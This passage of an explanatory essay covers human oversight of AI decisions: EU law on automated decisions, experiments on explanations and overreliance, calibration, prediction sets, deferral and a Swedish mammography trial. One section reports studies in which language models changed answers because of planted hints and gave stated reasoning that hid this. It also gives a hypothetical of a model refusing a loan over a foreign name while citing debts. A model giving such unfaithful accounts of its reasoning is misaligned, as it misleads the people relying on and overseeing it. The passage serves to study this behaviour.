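A stop button is also safer to use on some systems than on others. Someone can stop a factory robot with little harm, but Bainbridge pointed out that an aircraft in the air has to be kept stable and can't just shut down. Stopping a benefits system may leave thousands of families without money. Such systems can be stopped safely only if there is a working alternative, such as staff who still know how to process claims by hand.

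Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. A lookalike could also mislead both people, as in Robert Williams's case, unless one of them has to look for evidence other than the face.

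None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI covered by EU product safety laws, such as some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
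| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exemption for existing systems could last a long time. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling others of the same type and model afterwards, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private bank could use a credit model from November 2027 for years without meeting Article 14. The exemption may also discourage improvements. A model needs updating as borrowers and the economy change, but a company might avoid a major redesign because it would bring the model under the new rules.

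The same amendment relaxed a duty about "AI literacy", or people's understanding of AI. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### When does a score become a decision?

People in the EU already have some protection under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives them the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

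The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company could have an employee approve every automated refusal and claim that a human made the decision. European data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines finalised in 2018. They said that a token gesture doesn't count, and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with another version of the problem, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score for her from SCHUFA. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it made no decisions, because the lender decided whether to grant a loan.

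The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice also reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law, because the agency that understood the score would not count as having made a decision, and the lender that made the decision could not explain the score.

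This is a sensible way to judge a prediction's role, because it depends on what people do with the score. A score that lenders nearly always follow isn't advisory, even if it's described that way. Automation bias therefore has a legal consequence, because lenders who defer to a score out of habit can bring the agency that produced it under Article 22.

The judgment didn't specify how often a lender has to follow a score before it "draws strongly" on it. The rate of agreement would be a poor test, because an officer can agree with a score without relying on it. A better test would be how often officers changed their first answer to match the score, but few lenders are likely to have records of this unless they ask officers for an answer before showing them the score.

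## Do explanations help people catch wrong predictions?

The woman in the SCHUFA case wanted to know how the agency had calculated her score so that she could dispute it. Loan officers and doctors might also use an explanation to judge whether a prediction is wrong. Most experiments have found that explanations help people do this little or not at all, although researchers long expected them to help. The main exceptions are explanations that let a person check the answer quickly.

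### A readable model and an explained one

Some models are simple enough for a person to read. For example, a bank might add up points for each applicant and refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 20%.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 2 |
| Owes more than 40% of a year's income | 1 |
| Has held the job for less than a year | 1 |

| Total points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
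|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% |

An applicant has three points because she missed a payment and owes 45% of her income, so the bank refuses her. She can see that paying off some debt would reduce her risk to 12%. If the loan officer learns that the missed payment was the bank's own mistake, he can remove the two points it added, which reduces her risk to 5%.

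Other models combine hundreds of inputs in ways nobody can follow. Developers often explain a prediction from one of these models with feature attribution, which divides the output among the inputs. SHAP, a popular method, uses a formula from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. Suppose an opaque model gives this applicant a risk of 42%, and only her debts and her missed payment are unusual.

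| Facts taken from her file | Model's average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Debts only | 30% |
| Missed payment only | 24% |
| Both | 42% |

If we add her debts first, they raise the risk by 10 percentage points and the missed payment then adds 12. In the opposite order, the missed payment adds 4 and the debts add 18. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 14 points for the debts and 8 for the missed payment. In general,

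$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \dots + \phi_n$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output for the applicant, $\phi_0$ is the average output and each other $\phi$ is the contribution of one input. Here, 20 + 14 + 8 = 42.

The attributions always add up to the output, but they don't show how the model reached it. In this example, 8 of the 22 extra points appear only when high debts and a missed payment occur together, but the explanation doesn't show this. Unlike the points score, which is itself the model, the attributions summarise another model's behaviour.

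*Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (Hoque, Shin and Elmqvist, 2024) also uses a refused loan to illustrate SHAP. They say that someone who learns that debt mattered more than demographic factors gains confidence and something to act on. The extra confidence helps only if the refusal was right.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that always matched the opaque model could replace it, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin says that if it is wrong in a tenth of cases, people can't trust it or the model it explains.

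A user can often see when the explanation and the model give different answers. A more serious problem is an explanation that gives the same answer as the model for different reasons. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, a secret risk score used in American courts, of racial bias. Its evidence included a simpler model that imitated COMPAS and used race as an input. Rudin points out that race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model can use race to imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

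Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data with meaningful columns, such as loan files, but many developers accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. On data from Broward County in Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. A computer found these rules by searching for the best balance between accuracy and brevity.

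In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model, which performed as well as the opaque ones and won a prize.

She argues that such results occur because many different models usually fit limited data almost equally well. If there are enough good models, at least one is probably readable.

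Long lists of inputs also lead to mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of COMPAS's 130 factors, about 73% of people will have at least one error on their form ($1 - 0.99^{130}$). If a judge can't see what a score includes, she can't tell how to adjust it for a fact it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would make companies report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This seems sensible even to someone who doubts the rest of her argument, since a bank should know how much accuracy it gains from a model it can't read.

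Rudin's argument faces several good objections. COMPAS is a weak example because, as she acknowledges, experts designed it without machine learning and it would be readable if its owner published it, so it shows the harm of secrecy more than of complexity. Most of her evidence comes from data in tables, although her colleagues have built a readable image classifier that identifies a bird by comparing its head or feathers with typical examples, and it is about as accurate as the opaque network it came from. But nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does.

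The philosopher Alex John London (2019) makes a different objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it worked. He thinks we should judge a medical model the same way, mainly by careful tests of its accuracy. This is persuasive for deciding whether to use a model, but a doctor can't tell from its average accuracy whether it is wrong about the patient in front of her.

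Finally, people may fail to notice a mistake even in a model they can read.

### Guessing the price of a flat

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a model. Some saw a model that used two facts about each flat, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group could see how the model calculated its prediction, for example that it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the flats, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

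People who could see how the two-fact model worked were better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people shown an opaque eight-fact model followed that model's predictions. Their estimates would have been more accurate if they had followed the predictions exactly.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added more than $1 million for the bathrooms alone, so it priced the flat far too high. Participants who could see the model's workings had the information to spot this mistake, but they corrected it less than those who saw only the prediction. The same happened when the researchers divided all the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States.

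In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and this time seeing its workings made no difference. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the flat itself, so in the fourth experiment they warned some participants that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved people's estimates, and among those who received it, seeing the workings no longer did significant harm.

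These participants were not property experts, and their pay did not depend on their accuracy. A bank's credit analyst might study a model's workings more carefully. The result does not refute Rudin, because the readable model still helped its designers, who found the misleading flats by reading it and seeing that it overvalued bathrooms. But they had time to study the model as a whole, while participants were judging one flat after another.

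### Explanations that make people agree

Explanations can improve decisions without helping anyone catch errors. If a model is much more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that earlier studies reporting benefits had used such models. Bansal's team instead chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, and tested 1,626 people on three tasks. In two of the tasks, people judged whether beer or book reviews were positive. In the third, they answered logic questions from an American law school admission test.

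On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Also highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI did not change this significantly (88%). The results were similar on the other tasks, and explanations written by people did no better.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They became more willing to agree with it in both cases. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, so the AI's mistakes may have been easier to recognise.

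Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the two most likely answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less on those questions, but they still had to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Doctors have had similar difficulties. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions came from models the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to favour pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. With a biased model, the map could highlight something irrelevant, such as bone, which should have been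 a warning.

| Predictions shown | Change from 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased models, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI models could be biased in this way, so training might help. But these results give little reason to hope that a strange explanation will alert doctors to a bad model.

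Heat maps add little even when nobody has planted a bias. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. The review also describes a study in which people found explanations based on altered images easier to understand and more satisfying than other kinds, but this is weak evidence that they would catch more errors.

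Some favourable results come from studies that could not have shown whether explanations help people catch wrong predictions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but all the advice in the study was correct, so making people agree with it more often could only help them.

### Mazes and the cost of checking

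People may ignore explanations because checking them takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using mazes in five studies of 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

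Showing people a drawn route made them accept fewer wrong exits in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but made no difference in small and medium mazes. Solving a 50 by 50 maze takes a long time, while checking whether a line crosses a wall is much quicker. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too, so their theory does not predict exactly how hard a task has to be before explanations help.

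Other results supported the theory. Written directions ("left, up, right") reduced overreliance less than a drawn route did, presumably because people had to trace them square by square. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for a right one. Overreliance is therefore partly a choice about effort, and the loan officer with 72 seconds per application has good reason not to check. An organisation can influence that choice through the time and rewards it gives its staff.

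In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld generalise this, arguing that explanations improve joint decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no linked points match. Most research on explanations has instead tried to show how the model works.

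The same kind of explanation can help people check a prediction in one task but not in another. Suppose an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights this fact in a trusted encyclopedia. The user can accept the answer after reading one line. Now suppose the AI classifies a film review as positive and highlights praise for the special effects. The review might still end by calling the film terrible, so the user has to read all of it to check.

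Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether people and AI together outperformed either alone.

| Result | Explanation allowed verification | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Better together | 5 | 3 |
| Not better together | 0 | 21 |

In the three results at the top right, people had done better with the AI's answer and confidence alone, so the explanation may have added nothing.

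This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, and only five did. A fairer test would have other researchers classify the explanations before an experiment begins. The proposal is also close to a tautology, that explanations help people catch errors when they make errors easy to catch. It still leads to useful predictions, such as that a list of influential factors should not help much in predicting crime or sepsis, however accurately it describes the model.

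No explanation can show a loan officer whether an applicant will repay, but it can still help her check some of the data behind the prediction, such as the applicant's income. Those checks would catch a mistyped number, but they wouldn't show whether the model gives too much weight to short employment.

### Results from 2026

Recent experiments mostly fit the proposal, though few were designed to test it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy on the 46 questions it had answered correctly, but not meaningfully on the 76 it had got wrong. Seeing two answers gives people no way to check either one. When people instead answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, the benefit was not limited to the questions it had got right.

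Trivia questions should suit explanations better, since people can often recognise a right answer they could not recall. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help abandoned a right answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, and missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a right one. But the features of explanations that made people trust an answer differed from those that predicted whether it was correct. Teams also missed 64.5% of their chances to correct a wrong answer when one AI had confirmed it.

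Designers who follow Fok and Weld's proposal would show people evidence about the question instead of information about the model. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, also distinguishes between helping users consider the evidence for themselves and helping them understand the AI. But evidence takes time to read, and a chatbot may link to a real article that doesn't support its claim, as often happened in the HalluHard test.

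### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can write an explanation for almost any answer, but the explanation is also predicted text, and training does not ensure that it describes the calculations inside the network that produced the answer. Reasons written after the answer can't have caused it. Newer "reasoning" models write out their steps first, so the answer can depend on those steps, but it can also depend on something in the question that is missing from them.

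Researchers test whether a model's explanation reveals what influenced its answer by adding a hint to the question, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the hint. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues put several solved questions before the real one and made option A correct in all of them. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons unrelated to the pattern. Only one of 426 explanations for answers influenced by this and other hints mentioned the hint.

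Reasoning models have done better, though not well. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models hints, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

The percentages cover only cases in which a planted hint had changed the answer, so they don't show that most stated reasoning is false. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. Some models gave the same answer to both and argued for it each time. This systematic inconsistency affected 13% of question pairs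 for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned first. All these models are now out of date, so the rates may be quite different for the models of October 2026.

When the reasons for a decision matter as well as the result, an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes the model's reasoning. Suppose a language model refuses a loan because of the applicant's foreign name but writes that her debts are too high. The loan officer can verify that her debts are high, and doing so will make him more confident in a discriminatory decision. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. They are right about a mathematical proof, because if every step is valid, the result is true however the model found it.

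### Controls instead of explanations

In Issues in Science and Technology, Shneiderman supports explainable AI but calls it "a still better approach" to give people visual control panels that let them follow a process as it happens. He wants designers to make interfaces understandable from the start, so that many explanations become unnecessary.

A bank could apply this idea by giving applicants a form that shows the likely decision as they adjust sliders for income, debt and loan size. Before applying, an applicant could then see that she is likely to be approved for £8,000 but not for £10,000. A paragraph explaining her refusal would come too late for that, and would cover only what the bank chose to explain. The sliders would work even if the model were opaque.

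The sliders would show her what the model does, but not whether it is right. If the model gave too much weight to short employment, the sliders would reproduce that mistake without flagging it. The experiments on apartment prices also give a reason not to put too much on the screen. In diagnosis, a panel that flags an unusual patient may be more useful than one that displays every setting.

### Appeals, debugging and audits

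Explanations can be worth having even if they don't help anyone catch a wrong prediction on the spot, because refused applicants need them to appeal. After a phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people are entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The court said a complex formula is not enough, and suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result.

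For example, the bank could tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if she had owed £1,000 less. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may not be the easiest one for a particular person. Someone might find it easier to stay in a new job for six months than to repay £1,000. The bank could partly solve this by listing several changes.

Developers use explanations to find faults before a model reaches users. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appears on images from mobile machines. She accepts that even an explanation added afterwards would have exposed this. So a heat map that gives little help to a busy doctor can be valuable to an engineer who has time to examine hundreds of them and ask why so many highlight the corner of the image.

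An auditor may want to know whether a credit model relies on race or on a stand-in such as postcode. She can test an opaque model by changing one input at a time, but this only tests the inputs she thinks to change. With the points score, she can read the whole list of inputs in a minute. She should also compare the score's errors across groups, because a model that never uses race can still wrongly refuse one group more often than another.

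## How should a system show its uncertainty and handle its errors?

Explanations seldom show a loan officer that a particular prediction is wrong. But a system can show her how likely a prediction is to be wrong and pass doubtful cases to a person. The bank can also make the remaining mistakes easier to find and reverse.

### Measuring calibration

To check whether a model is well calibrated, developers sort its predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use a measure called expected calibration error, which combines the gaps into one number:

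$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ is the number of bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. For each bin, acc is the share of predictions that were right and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a credit model makes 1,000 predictions.

| Predictions in bin | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
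|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 91% | 4 points |
| 300 | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| 100 | 65% | 50% | 15 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 5.4 percentage points. This average hides the 15-point gap in the last bin, so developers sometimes report the largest gap as well. Even an expected calibration error of zero can hide errors, because overconfidence about self-employed applicants can cancel out equal underconfidence about employees in the same bin.

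Guo and colleagues found that newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated than older ones. On a standard set of images, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a more accurate network with 110 layers was substantially overconfident. One reason is that a large network can keep improving its training score by becoming more confident, even after it classifies almost all its training examples correctly.

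They recommend a simple correction called temperature scaling. Developers divide the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen using separate cases, before converting them to probabilities. For example, if the raw scores for two options would give one of them a probability of 98%, dividing the scores by two lowers it to 88%. This corrects the model's confidence but doesn't fix wrong answers, because the options stay in the same order.

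*VOLTA* (2026) cites later work in which some newer network designs were both accurate and well calibrated. A bank should still measure calibration on its own recent applicants, because a model that is well calibrated for one population may not be for another.

### Does showing confidence improve decisions?

Showing people a model's confidence seems to affect their trust in the model more than the quality of their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked people to predict whether someone's income was above a certain level. People who saw the model's confidence followed the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, but their predictions were no more accurate.

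When a well-calibrated model gives a yes-or-no answer with 60% confidence, rejecting such answers helps only if the person is right more than 60% of the time on the same cases. People often find those cases hard too. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants who saw an AI's answer and confidence did better than people or the AI did alone. But everyone who saw the answers also saw the confidence, so we can't tell how much the confidence contributed.

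A model's confidence can also affect how confident people are in themselves. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions from 1 to 7. Their ratings were about 0.25 points higher when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low, but only about 0.14 higher when its advice was right than when it was wrong. These differences are small, but *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) warns that people who misjudge their own ability may also misjudge when to rely on an AI, and an overconfident model could make this worse.

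Confidence scores are therefore probably more useful for deciding which cases need attention than for helping someone judge the case in front of her.

### Prediction sets

A system can list every answer it can't reasonably rule out, called a prediction set, instead of giving one answer and a percentage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains a popular way to build these sets so that they contain the right answer at a rate the user chooses.

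Suppose a hospital will accept sets of possible diagnoses that miss the right one 10% of the time. It takes 99 past patients with known diagnoses whose records weren't used to train the model. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the model was badly wrong. The hospital sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as its cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.

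For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis that scores no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, this means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the model assigns probabilities of 70% to pneumonia, 20% to heart failure and 10% to a blood clot, the set contains pneumonia and heart failure.

The set has at least a 90% chance of containing the right diagnosis, however bad the model is. This is because, if the new patient is no different in kind from the 99 earlier patients, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are put in order, and 90 of those places are within the cut-off. A bad model meets the guarantee by producing large sets, which are of little use.

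The guarantee is an average over all the samples of 99 patients that the hospital might have drawn. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that an unlucky sample can give a substantially lower rate. With 99 patients, there is about a 6% chance that the sets will contain the right diagnosis less than 85% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps the rate between 88% and 92%.

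The 90% guarantee is also an average over patients. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine sets that are always right for a group making up 90% of the population and always wrong for the remaining 10%. These sets meet the guarantee but are useless to everyone in the smaller group. A hospital can calculate a separate cut-off for each group it knows about if it has enough past cases from each, but no method can, in general, guarantee 90% for every individual patient.

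The method's most serious limit is that it assumes new patients resemble the earlier ones. Suppose the hospital starts using the model in its emergency department, where symptoms are less clear, and the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability below 15% for one patient in four. The sets will now miss the correct diagnosis 25% of the time instead of 10%, and they may not get any longer, so doctors may have no warning. Some versions of the method handle certain kinds of distribution shift, but they need information about how the cases have changed or a steady supply of correct answers.

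Even researchers can break the assumption by accident. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) criticise an earlier experiment because its organisers picked the test images by hand, which made the guarantee invalid.

Their own experiment randomly assigned 450 people to identify objects photographed from odd angles, emotions in online comments, or the kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. It also randomly assigned them to get no help, see the model's three most likely answers, or see a prediction set that varied in length. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

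People given prediction sets were more accurate on all three tasks than those given no help or fixed lists of three answers. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people given three answers. They weren't consistently faster. They benefited most when the set contained only one answer. When the model was poor at recognising a type of object, such as a bandage or a battery, it tended to make people worse at recognising that object too.

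This is good evidence that a list whose length reflects the model's uncertainty is better than a list of fixed length. It is weaker evidence for using prediction sets at all, because nobody in the experiment saw the obvious alternative, the model's best answer with its confidence. On two of the three tasks, including the one about emotions (67.2%), the model's best answer was right more often than the people who used its sets.

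*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises the related problem that there is no well-defined best way for a person to use a prediction set. If a doctor sees "pneumonia or heart failure", she doesn't know which is likelier, or by how much. With calibrated probabilities, she could work out whether another test is worth doing.

### When should a system refer a case to a person?

A system that can estimate its own chance of error can also leave some decisions to a person, which researchers call deferral. Let $p$ be the model's calibrated confidence in its answer, $C$ the cost of an error, $r$ the cost of a review and $h$ the share of cases that the reviewer gets wrong. If the model decides alone, the expected cost is $(1-p)C$. If a person decides, it is the cost of the review plus the cost of that person's errors. The system should therefore refer a case when

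$$(1-p)C > r + hC \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad p < 1 - h - \frac{r}{C}$$

Suppose an error costs a bank £1,000, a review costs £20 and the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time. A review then costs £70 on average, including the reviewer's errors, and the bank should refer cases when the model's confidence is below 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93. At 90% confidence, accepting the model's decision costs £100 on average, so the bank should refer the case. At 95%, it costs £50, so the bank should accept the decision.

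The threshold depends heavily on the cost of an error. If an error costs only £200, the threshold falls to 0.85, because a £20 review is harder to justify. The rule treats all errors as equally costly, but a bank may lose much more from a bad loan than from turning away a good customer, while the customer may lose more from being turned away. A bank that counts only its own losses will send too few of the cases that matter to applicants for review.

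Poor calibration near the threshold can be expensive. In the calibration example, the model gave 600 predictions 95% confidence, but only 91% of them were correct. The bank would accept these predictions without review, although errors would cost an average of £90 per prediction and a review would cost £70. It would lose £12,000 compared with reviewing them all. The bin with the 15-point gap does less harm because the system would refer those cases for review anyway.

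### Learning what to refer

The rule so far uses a single error rate for the reviewer, but a loan officer may be excellent at judging shop owners and poor at judging farmers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a model to take account of such differences. They add "refer to the expert" to the list of possible answers and use past cases for which they know both the expert's answer and the right one. For each case, training tries to reduce

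$$L = -\log q_y - \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log q_{\perp}$$

where $q_y$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer $y$, $q_{\perp}$ is the probability it gives to referring the case, and $m$ is the expert's answer. The term $\mathbf{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, the model can therefore reduce $L$ only by learning the right answer. When the expert was right, it can also do so by learning to refer. In theory, the result is a system that refers a case whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Developers can add a cost for each review, which leads back to the rule above, except that $h$ now varies from case to case.

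Mozannar and Sontag show that training a model together with its rule for referring cases to people can work better than training the most accurate model possible and choosing which cases to refer afterwards. Suppose a simple model can learn to judge either employees or the self-employed well, but not both, and loan officers already judge employees perfectly. A model trained by itself will do badly on both groups, whereas one trained together with its referral rule can learn to judge the self-employed well and leave employees to the officers.

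Tests of the method covered images, offensive language and chest X-rays, but the X-ray tests used simulated experts. Real experts get tired and change jobs, and a system trained on one doctor's strengths may refer the wrong cases to her replacement.

Whichever method a bank uses, it should measure the reviewer's error rate on the cases the system refers. Suppose a reviewer is wrong in 2% of 900 easy cases and 32% of 100 hard ones, which is 5% overall. If the system refers only the hard cases, the right value of $h$ is 0.32, and the threshold falls from 0.93 to 0.66. A bank that kept using 0.93 would pay people to replace many of the model's answers with worse ones. The danger is realistic because Cresswell and colleagues found that people did worse on examples where the model was less certain.

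The bank should also measure $h$ under reviewers' actual working conditions. If reviewers will see the model's answer, they should see it during the test. If the system refers so many cases that reviewers have only 72 seconds for each, the test should allow 72 seconds per case.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence for allocating human attention by risk comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system helped determine how many radiologists read each mammogram.

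*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those with scores of 1–9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks.

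The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a woman's screening found nothing, either before her next screening or within two years of her last one.

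| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and the same specificity. The result is impressive, and unlike most experiments on doctors and AI, it comes from real patients in an ordinary screening programme.

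The result for interval cancers is less clear. The difference between 82 and 93 could easily be due to chance, although Lund University claimed "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more in return for the saved work, so the trial showed that the new procedure was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but it did not show that the procedure was better.

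Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers occurred. Many of the other extra cancers may be ones that a later screening would have found, and treating them earlier could help. Some may be cancers that would never have harmed the woman, and treating those does harm. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, because most were small and invasive. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial measured neither deaths from breast cancer nor overdiagnosis, so the effect of AI screening on them is unknown.

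MASAI used a cautious form of deferral in which a radiologist read every mammogram, so the results don't show that the AI could safely clear a woman by itself. The trial also can't separate the effect of allocating readings from that of showing radiologists the AI's scores and marks. All the readings took place at one centre, where most of the radiologists were experienced.

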